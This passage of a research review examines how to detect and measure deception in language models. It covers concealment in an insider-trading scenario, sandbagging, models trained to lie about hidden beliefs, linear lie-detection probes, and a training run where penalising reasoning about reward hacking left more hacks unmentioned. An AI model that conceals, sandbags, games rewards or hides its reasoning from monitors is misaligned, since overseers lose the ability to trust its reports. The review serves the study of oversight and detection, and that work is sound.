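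They also found a simple way to tell some of these cases apart. They told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, then asked it about itself. It almost always dropped the MASK characters, but when the system prompt had called it Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept saying it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues think this prompt changed what the model took to be true. If so, it would be a mistake to call its answer a lie.

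Restored accuracy has the same problem. Smith and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on a question from an early version of Kretschmar and colleagues' Harm Pressure dataset. In the question, a user announces a plan to make a biological weapon and demands a one-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that its answer was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A model that admits its answer is deliberately wrong is hardly deceiving the user, but the reply lowers its accuracy score just as a concealed falsehood would.

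Park and colleagues answer the role-play objection by arguing that models can adopt deceptive roles unexpectedly and that people are harmed all the same. They are right about the risk, but their reply doesn't help with explanations, because a component that makes a model play along with any scenario would look like a component for deception. Researchers could check for this by giving the model an honest character to play in an equally fictional scene.

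High agreement between judges and human annotators does not guarantee that deception labels are correct either. DeceptionBench reports 97.1 per cent agreement with humans, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18 per cent of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to determine the truth.

### Four mistaken inferences

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, begins with a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether it writes "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not". The second determines whether it adds that it will admit this to the user or that it won't. A quarter of the time, the system says that it will trade and won't admit it. Under a criterion based only on the text, it would count as deceitful in those cases, although neither coin has anything to do with what the user will believe.

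Biased coins make the result look worse without changing the mechanism. If the first coin lands on trading 80 per cent of the time and the second lands on not admitting it 90 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of the outputs describe a cover-up. The rate of concealment is still 90 per cent whether or not there is anything to conceal, which is the sign that concealment serves no purpose.

Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers make when they infer a mechanism from behaviour:

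| Mistake | What researchers observe | What they wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason | The choice or reason existed at that earlier point |
| Selection misattribution | Sampling produces a false answer | The model scored the false answer above the true one |
| Utility misattribution | The model scores a false answer above the true one | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
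| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads when this brings an advantage | The strategy originated in the model |

Shkolnikov tested each inference on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open models whose token scores are available before sampling.

The test of deferred commitment was a guessing game. The model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the activations were the same, and any choice they contained had to be the same too. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

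In a second version, the prompt stated the secret choice ("index 8"). Both models gave that choice about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability, and when asked for the corresponding number instead of the index, they gave the right one in all 160 cases, so they can keep a secret when one exists. When Shkolnikov let the software sample a choice and put it into the conversation, the models' later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time, and so did their explanations of why they had chosen it. These explanations cannot report the original reason for the choice, because the software sampled it at random.

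Earlier researchers had interpreted changing answers in such a game as drift in the model's beliefs. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the drift almost disappeared when the model had a real choice to remember. In the first version, there is no component that stores the secret number, so a search for one would fail. This argument depends on the model having nowhere to write its choice. A model that reasons privately before replying "DONE" could put a number in that reasoning, and its runs would then differ.

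### How sampling can produce a false statement

Suppose the true answer is "Yes" and its logit is 1.5 higher than that of "No". The temperature, T, is a setting that divides every logit before softmax. If only these two answers are possible, then:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5 / T))

Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit and discards the rest. The last column uses a limit of 95 per cent.

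| Temperature | Chance of the true answer | Chance of the false answer | Chance of the false answer with top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The model scores the true answer higher than the false one in every row. But at a temperature of 1, a report containing five such answers, sampled independently, would include at least one false statement 63 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, top-p sampling removes the false answer, so the same model appears perfectly honest.

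Shkolnikov found both effects with questions about a twenty-line equipment log, such as whether more than four entries recorded something being taken offline. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. If that rate holds for each model separately, chance produces false answers in roughly 5 per cent of all Gemma's samples and 1 per cent of Qwen's. Chance errors at these rates are enough to spoil a study of rare lies, but they could not explain why a model denies insider trading most of the time.

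In another condition, a random selector outside the model chose between the two answers and returned the false one about 53 per cent of the time. This result illustrates the coin-flip argument but hardly tests it, because a fair random choice between a true and a false answer will be wrong about half the time.

### What changed the preference for concealment

For the other two inferences, Shkolnikov rebuilt the stock-trading scenario, which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had introduced in 2023. The prompt contained the tip and the completed trade, and the model then had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether it had received inside information. Shkolnikov scored the two possible answers without generating any text:

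concealment preference = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

In one comparison, the prompt said either that Amy knew nothing about the trade beyond the report or that she had already seen the tip. The answer did not affect the gains in either case. A general preference for false answers should be the same in both conditions, whereas an aim to mislead Amy should weaken if she already knows about the tip.

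| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy does not know, average over all questions | +33 points | +13 points |
| Amy does not know, "Yes" means admitting | +59 | +25 |
| Amy does not know, "Yes" means concealing | +8 | +1 |
| Alpha told to maximise returns, concealment protects the gains | +12 | +9 |
| Alpha told to maximise returns, concealment forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 |
| Tactic supplied, compared with objective and circumstances only | +48 | +24 |

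The first row is the best evidence of sensitivity to what the recipient knows. The next two rows show that much of the effect depends on the wording of the question. Gemma's results correspond to a shift of about 33 points towards concealment and 25 towards the word "No", if the two shifts simply add up. Part of the shift towards "No" could come from the prompt, which says that Amy "has no information" in only one of the two conditions. A follow-up on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

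The experiments did not establish that the models conceal to protect the gains. If that were the reason, the instruction to maximise returns should reduce concealment once concealment costs money. Instead, the instruction still increased concealment slightly, although by less than before. (Both rows on returns come from questions in which "Yes" means admitting.) But the models failed checks on whether they understood the payoffs in these conditions, so the result may only show confusion about the rules. Shkolnikov rightly treats it as exploratory. A cleaner test would compare denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with falsely admitting one that did not, which has no benefit.

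The last row concerns where the strategy came from. One prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and explained that naming the source would forfeit them. A second prompt also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis and leave out the tip, and this produced far more concealment. Unsurprisingly, giving the model a motive is not equivalent to giving it an instruction. Even a smaller effect from the motive alone could mean that the model works out some of the strategy for itself.

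Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective originating in a model, because training data or the prompt could always have supplied it. Probably no result could meet this standard, since everything a model does depends on its training and its input. People also learn to lie from others, and we usually still blame them for lying. Experiments can show whether a model can derive a deceptive strategy in a situation unlike its training examples, and that question matters more for safety.

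### What a token preference leaves out

Users read sampled text, not logits. If a financial assistant gives a false answer one time in five, it doesn't help customers that the true answer had a higher score. The sampling software is part of the product, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception by its effect rightly doesn't separate it from the model. Shkolnikov accepts that such outputs can do harm and disputes only what they show about the mechanism.

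A preference between "Yes" and "No" is also a narrow measure of deception in ordinary writing. Suppose a model begins its report with "Based" 55 per cent of the time and with "I" 45 per cent of the time. Reports that begin with "Based" conceal the tip 40 per cent of the time, and those that begin with "I" conceal it 90 per cent of the time. Most reports that begin with the more likely token are honest, but 62.5 per cent of all reports conceal the tip (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9). A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence if it describes the public reasons for the trade and omits the tip.

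Some deceptive plans only become visible over several messages. Park and colleagues describe a game of *Diplomacy* in which CICERO, an AI system from Meta, played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a change of mind, and no single token score would have revealed the plan. In another game, CICERO explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have helped it win trust, but imitation of human players would explain the lie just as well.

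Researchers can make most of Shkolnikov's distinctions without token scores, by generating many complete replies in each condition. Random errors should be about equally common whether or not Amy knows about the tip. If false reports rise from 5 to 40 per cent when she doesn't know, sampling noise is not a plausible explanation. This method would also detect omissions and plans spread over many sentences, if the judge could recognise them. Token scores are still useful for finding small effects with little compute.

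### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Scoring this text is a behavioural criterion even if the user never sees it, because the model generates it as output. Smith and colleagues think that a model's explicit statement that it intends to deceive usually makes the label unambiguous. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it does not intend to deceive, since models can leave out what influenced their answers, as the models described earlier did when they followed an expert's wrong hint without mentioning it.

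Written reasoning can also interfere with a token-score measure. When Shkolnikov let the models reason before scoring their preference for concealment, about 87 per cent of the reasoning texts already stated the answer, so the score partly measured the models' consistency with what they had just written. Shkolnikov then cut each text before the first sentence that committed to an answer. With the shortened texts, supplying the tactic still raised the preference for concealment by about 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

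Training can make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised written reasoning about reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
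|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have thought the training was working. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the vocabulary hardly changed, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

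The last row is a share of the hacks, not of all tasks, so 63.6 per cent of hacks still left some trace in the reasoning at the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A count of mentioned hacks would therefore show a small improvement while the model was cheating more. Training may have favoured solutions that came with less incriminating text, so the figures don't show that the model hid its hacks on purpose.

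Written reasoning may become less useful even without such a penalty. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) studies how well OpenAI's models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but together they indicate that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Smith and colleagues add that future models might encode their reasoning or not reason in natural language at all.

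This also affects the labels researchers use to test other methods. If they label a reply as deceptive only when the reasoning admits the deception, they count all other deceptive replies as honest. A probe could then score perfectly by detecting talk about deception, and the test would not show whether the probe can detect deception the model never mentions.

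## Deception: probes that detect it and features that cause it

A deception probe uses the activations a model computes while processing a reply to score how likely the reply is to be deceptive. It requires neither a confession in the model's written reasoning nor a pair of tokens to compare. Researchers can test the probe by comparing its scores with labels, but a good result does not show that the model uses what the probe detects or that the labels were right.

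### How researchers train and score a probe

The usual deception probe is a logistic regression, for which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the formula:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation at one layer, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that examples labelled deceptive score high and those labelled honest score low. The weights define a direction, so the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

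Researchers usually average the token scores across a reply, which can hide a short lie. If ten tokens of a 100-token reply score 3 and the other 90 score −1, the average is −0.6, on the honest side of zero.

Researchers summarise a probe's performance in several ways. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it needs no threshold. Using the probe to flag replies does require a threshold. Researchers often choose one that flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies, then report the share of deceptive replies that it catches. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags and the share of honest replies that it doesn't. For both AUROC and balanced accuracy, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

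A probe's high score on new examples is good evidence that the activations contain information about the label. Barez and colleagues describe many studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to find sentence length, syntactic categories and much else in models' activations. But a model told to deceive has to process that instruction, so its activations will probably contain some trace of the instruction whether or not it affects a particular answer.

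Probes with similar accuracy can rely on different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. All of them had a training accuracy of at least 98 per cent, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about four of its 30 most important features with the probe that had no penalty. We therefore can't infer from the probes' accuracy which of these features the model uses.

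### A probe trained on two instructions

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The method, as described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), uses two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers follow both prompts with the same prewritten reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and train the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe can't learn to detect whether the statement is true.

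These training examples contain no actual deception, because the model writes none of the text. The probe still achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging).

Another headline result was that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across the ordinary replies. When they set it using whole-reply scores, the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing dataset fell to 73.2 per cent. Such a gap can arise, for example, when some ordinary one-word replies have high scores, because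 they hardly affect a percentile taken over tokens but each counts as much as a long reply in a percentile taken over replies.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B and found that performance varied greatly between datasets. They then trained probes on other pairs of instructions, each aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or dishonesty under pressure.

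| Test | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Explicitly instructed lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On the first test, the original probe did worse than chance, giving the honest reply the higher score about 63 per cent of the time. The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing how the probes scored on it. A single probe that they chose beforehand averaged 0.721.

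Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3 per cent. The researchers infer that the probes capture an intention to deceive and not the content of the statements. Each probe may instead learn whatever distinguishes its two instructions, including the role they describe.

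Separate probes, each trained on part of one dataset and tested on the rest, reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. But these probes could use any difference between the two groups, and their success doesn't show that the same difference exists in another dataset.

No newer probe is better on every test. On prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues found a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 for the original method, 0.82 for their own Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.81 for a version of the original trained on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. For the Did-You-Lie probe, researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, then use the activations at its yes-or-no answer. This probe does better than the others in tests where researchers prompted or trained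 models to keep a secret.

### Honest replies that set off the probes

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B on replies that resemble deception but aren't meant to fool anyone. One probe was trained on the instruction pairs described above, and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

Some tests use only replies that are honest in context, so each one that a probe flags is a false alarm. In one, the user asks for sarcasm and the model calls the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown". In another, the user proposes a game of "Wrong Answers Only" and the model describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. A model playing a medieval farmer explains that the human eye can see evil spirits. In the recital test, the model is an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Other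 tests ask it to translate or paraphrase a lie from a piece of fiction.

| Honest test | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | below 36% | below 36% |

These rates are far too high for a detector of deceptive intent. But a detector of known falsehoods should flag sarcasm and deliberately wrong answers, because the model presumably has the right information. Smith and colleagues discuss known falsehood as an alternative target and point out that it is probably much easier to elicit than strategic deception. A detector of known falsehoods would still miss deception by omission.

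The instruction-pair probe's results for the medieval peasant fit this reading, because it rarely flagged falsehoods that the character would believe. The role-play probe flagged nearly all of them, which doesn't fit. The low rate for the alien is less informative, because many of its replies may have been true. In the example that Gupta and colleagues give, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

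Reciting a lie and translating one both repeat it, but the probes flagged most recitals and relatively few translations. The probes may be responding to the role, since the recital prompt casts the model as a student with a fabricated excuse. Averaging over extra tokens could also dilute the score, because the translation and the paraphrase in Gupta and colleagues' examples end with a comment on how well they preserve the original.

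Gupta and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to all probes. They tested two probes on one model, and the instruction-pair probe was trained on unfinished factual statements but used to score complete replies.

### Removing the features behind a probe

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features that contribute to a probe's direction also affect the model's answers. They showed Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and had it answer "True" or "False". Their main probe was a truth direction that other researchers published in 2024. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 when the model was instructed to deceive.

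1. They used a sparse autoencoder to approximate the activation as a sum of 16,384 feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. If feature *i* has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, the probe's reading is roughly Σ fᵢ × (w · dᵢ).
2. They ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe.
3. They ranked them again by gradient, meaning how much a small change in the feature would change the logit difference between "True" and "False".
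4. They formed three groups of equal size: features near the top of both rankings, features near the top of the probe's ranking only, and random features.
5. They subtracted each group's contribution from the activation and counted how many answers changed.

Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings, although chance would produce fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues changed 13 per cent of the answers by removing 16 shared features, and 27 per cent by removing 54. Removing probe-only features changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Almost every reply was still a valid "True" or "False".

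The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. The share of changed answers peaked at 31 per cent when they removed 96 shared features and fell to 10 per cent when they removed all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

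Tiwari and colleagues also made an activation-aware selection, which accounts for both each feature's activity and its alignment with the probe. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1, and another has 0.3 and 5. The first contributes 0.09 to the probe's reading and the second 1.5. Ranking by alignment alone would rank the first feature higher, although removing it would hardly change anything.

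| 16 features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The probe-aligned features also made up more of the activation, so a larger change to the activation doesn't explain why the shared features affected more answers.

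The activation-aware selection, which Tiwari and colleagues made without using the model's answers, did best. Removing the probe's whole direction had about the same effect, changing 18.1 per cent of the answers. The results are therefore less damning than the title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests. In this experiment the probe's direction does affect the answer, but it would be a mistake to infer the mechanism from the probe's weights without considering which features are active.

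The shared features influence the model's choice between "True" and "False", but it is less clear that any of this concerns deception. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, though the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were far more "True" answers to change. The model had been instructed to respond incorrectly and would have scored close to zero if it had done so reliably, but its accuracy was 40 per cent. Removing the features lowered accuracy to 33 per cent, so it didn't make the model more honest.

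Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that most of their analysis rests on one model, one layer, one sparse autoencoder and one task. They also tried a second probe, which detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations kept only 26 per cent of that probe's signal. Removing the probe's features changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. They rightly drew no causal conclusions from those features.

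### A detector need not find the cause

A probe can be useful even if the model would behave the same way without the signal it detects. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogation, which works partly because liars tend to be stressed, even though stress isn't necessary for lying. A model might likewise have a feature that is active on false statements, whoever wrote them. That feature could help a lie detector without contributing to the lie.

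If steering a model by adding or removing a probe's direction doesn't change its replies, that weakens the claim that the direction causes deception, but the probe may still detect deceptive replies accurately. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for changing it.

A detector's usefulness depends on how common deception is and on what happens after an alarm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 73 per cent of them while flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 107 alarms, and about 7 are correct. An alarm alone would be a terrible basis for accusing a model of lying, but a person could read the 107 flagged replies much more easily than all 10,000.

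Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help auditors alongside other tools, even if they detect only something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that they support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5 per cent chance it believes it has a particular hidden goal.

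A signal that only correlates with deception can fade while the behaviour continues, as happened with hacking in Google's small training run. The signal may also be missing from other kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds to have separate mechanisms, and suggest that even strategic deception might lack a common one. Similarly, a chess program can often play the same tactic because its search keeps finding it, without any component that represents the tactic. Causal evidence would help here only if it came from several kinds of deception. Evidence that a feature drives "True" and "False" answers is weak evidence that it will be active when a model conceals insider trading.

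### Knowing when a model is lying

Measuring a lie detector's accuracy requires replies that are already known to be lies. Cooney and colleagues count a reply as a lie when the model believes the opposite of what it writes. Their dataset of prompted lies includes only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. These correct answers are reasonable evidence of what the model knows, but, as in the role-play cases above, a prompt that induces a false answer may also change what the model takes to be true.

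Another approach is to train a model to lie about something. Researchers call the result a model organism because they create it to study a particular fault. Training doesn't guarantee a lie, though, because a model trained to write that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

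Smith and colleagues anticipated that it would be hard to tell whether training has given a model a belief. Researchers need the same kinds of test as for any other model, and a model trained to hide the belief won't reveal it when asked. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts.

Cooney and colleagues used Qwen models trained to assume that the user is, for instance, a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models used the feminine form *allée*. On new questions like this, the two versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78 per cent of the time on average. An earlier model organism trained to assume that the user is female still assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time.

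They built 13 model organisms in total, including some that deliberately did badly at mathematics, and kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then compared four detectors by median balanced accuracy:

| Detector | What it scores | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
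| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at a follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Token scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge model | Written reasoning and reply | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge's range for prompted lies covers the two original Qwen models. The original probe did little better than chance on trained lies, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning it often ranked lies above honest replies. Part of the problem was therefore its threshold, which was based on ordinary replies and no longer suited the models trained to lie.

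Training was not the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model keep the same secret about gender, the original probe scored 0.50 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.85. The original probe failed on this kind of lie even when the model had not been trained to keep the secret, whereas the Did-You-Lie probe seems to have lost accuracy because of that training.

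The judge leads partly because Cooney and colleagues selected examples whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. They recognise a wider circularity, since proving that a model believes something other than what it writes is itself a form of lie detection. Any such test can include only lies that researchers can already detect in some setting, so it excludes the most worrying lies, which leave no trace that anyone knows how to find.

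Even a simple answer key can produce wrong labels. In the Harm Pressure dataset, a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct for Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the marked answer in 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The checker also makes mistakes, but if only half of its disagreements are right, the answer key is wrong for about one in six of the supposed lies. A perfect detector would lose accuracy on those samples, so a probe that learned the errors could outscore it.

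Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, because their actions can contradict what they write. If an agent deletes a file and then denies it, that is better evidence of a lie than two conflicting statements from a chatbot, although the agent may have lost track of what it did.

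## Choosing the criteria and reporting the result

Researchers who pick a score first and decide afterwards what it shows can easily claim too much. It is safer to start with the claim:

1. State the claim, including the model, the behaviour and the kind of prompt it covers.
2. Choose a criterion that could refute it.
3. Add a control for the likeliest way of passing by accident.
4. Decide in advance which result will count as success.
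5. Test on prompts that played no part in finding the mechanism.
6. Report all the criteria, including any that disagree.

### Matching the criterion to the claim

The claim "these heads cause refusal" is hard to refute because almost any change in the model's scores would fit it. A more testable claim is that replacing these six heads' activations with those from harmless requests will at least halve this model's refusals of direct requests for dangerous instructions. If refusals fall by only a tenth, the second claim is wrong, even if the logit difference changes a lot.

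The table suggests a criterion for each of the five claims that an explanation can make, with refusal as the example.

| Claim | Criterion | Control | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations represent the property | Internal: a probe's accuracy on new prompts | The same probe trained on shuffled labels; prompts matched for topic and wording | The probe detects a role, a topic or the way the prompts end |
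| The model uses the representation | Internal: change in logit difference or refusal log-odds after patching | Random components or directions, with a change of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would move the score |
| The representation determines the response | Behavioural: human-labelled refusals | Annotators who don't know the condition; a check for incoherent text | The model still declines, but in words that the labels miss |
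| It does so specifically | Both: KL on harmless prompts, and results on unrelated tasks | Random components of the same size | The unrelated tasks were ones that the intervention could hardly affect |
| Nothing else does the same job | Behavioural: refusals that remain after removing the mechanism, alone and with suspected backups | New searches that exclude the first mechanism; other kinds of prompt | The prompts bring out only one of several mechanisms |

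For sycophancy on factual questions, researchers can replace the refusal count in the third row with restored accuracy. For deception, they can compare how often a model makes false statements to someone who knows the truth and to someone who doesn't.

No experiment can confirm the claim in the last row, because any search could have missed a second mechanism. Researchers who make this claim should therefore report how thoroughly they searched for one.

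### Controls and formal tests for circuits

Random components of the same size as the mechanism are the most widely useful control. Barez and colleagues recommend them both for tests that remove the mechanism and for tests that keep it while replacing everything else.

Shi and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. They drew 100 random circuits and counted how many reproduced the full model less faithfully than the proposed circuit did. The proposed circuit must beat at least 96 of them before we can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it beats at least 90 per cent of all such circuits.

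Outperforming random circuits of the same size is easy, because most small random circuits do very little. Outperforming larger ones is harder, partly because they may contain the proposed circuit. The published circuits for the Mary and John sentences and for completing a later year still did significantly better than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the full model. They are therefore far from arbitrary, although both failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

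The results for removing circuits were harder to interpret. Removing any of the four circuits found in Transformer models did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. But when the replacement signals came from a corrupt prompt, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone for the Mary and John sentences and the later years. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

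Their strict tests have different reference points:

- Equivalence compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. The circuit passes if each of them wins about half the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence concerns the rest of the model after the circuit's removal. If its scores still vary with the full model's from prompt to prompt, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
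- Minimality checks for superfluous edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges and record how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

The minimality test showed that about half the edges in the circuit for later years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

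The equivalence test measures how often a circuit scores higher than the full model but not by how much, which is a weakness when judging explanations of refusal. A circuit would pass even if its refusal log-odds were 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the other half.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not show a difference, so a small sample makes passing easier. With 30 prompts, a circuit could score worse than the full model on 21 of them and still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

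### Setting a threshold

Ready-made thresholds can be misleading. *D01 — Circuit Faithfulness*, an online guide to circuit tests, classifies a circuit as "highly faithful" if its average divergence from the full model is below 0.05. The circuit in Case B, the earlier example with two nearly tied opening tokens, would pass easily, even though under greedy decoding it complies where the full model refuses.

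The same guide treats a circuit as both necessary and sufficient if restoring it to a damaged model recovers over 90 per cent of performance, but restoring it tests only sufficiency.

Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds in their framework may be arbitrary. They also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, so a 95 per cent threshold would rule out nearly all circuits. A threshold is easier to defend if it uses the units of the claim. Someone who claims that a mechanism determines whether a model refuses should state, before seeing any replies, how many percentage points the refusal rate must fall to support the claim.

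An average can meet the threshold while the effect depends on phrasing. Barez and colleagues propose a score for this, where s is the effect of the intervention on each paraphrase of a request:

paraphrase consistency = 1 − variance of s / average of s²

If an intervention lowers refusal log-odds by 2 on each of three paraphrases of a request, its consistency is 1. If it lowers them by 4, 2 and 0, the average effect is still 2, but the consistency is 0.6. The full score averages consistency over many requests.

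### How many replies are enough

Frank's finding that Phi-4-mini still refused in 30 of 30 replies after an intervention on its leading head sounds conclusive, but 30 replies can't rule out a modest effect. If the true rate of non-refusal is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the one-sided 95 per cent limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

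For 30 replies, the limit is 9.5 per cent. The intervention could therefore have stopped nearly one refusal in ten. Lowering the limit below 1 per cent takes 299 replies without an exception, and each exception makes the requirement larger:

| Non-refusals observed | Replies needed to put the rate below 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Results near the middle of the range are even less certain. If 18 of 30 replies are refusals, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 42 to 75 per cent, so the intervention might have removed a quarter of the refusals or more than half of them.

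Comparing two conditions takes more data than many interpretability papers use. Researchers need about 200 replies per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90 to 80 per cent. They usually need fewer if they use the same prompts in both conditions and count how many replies changed in each direction.

These figures assume that the replies are independent. Ten sampled replies to each of 30 prompts make 300 replies, but if the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, the 300 replies carry only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Under greedy decoding, the ten replies to each prompt would be identical, so the effective sample size would be 30.

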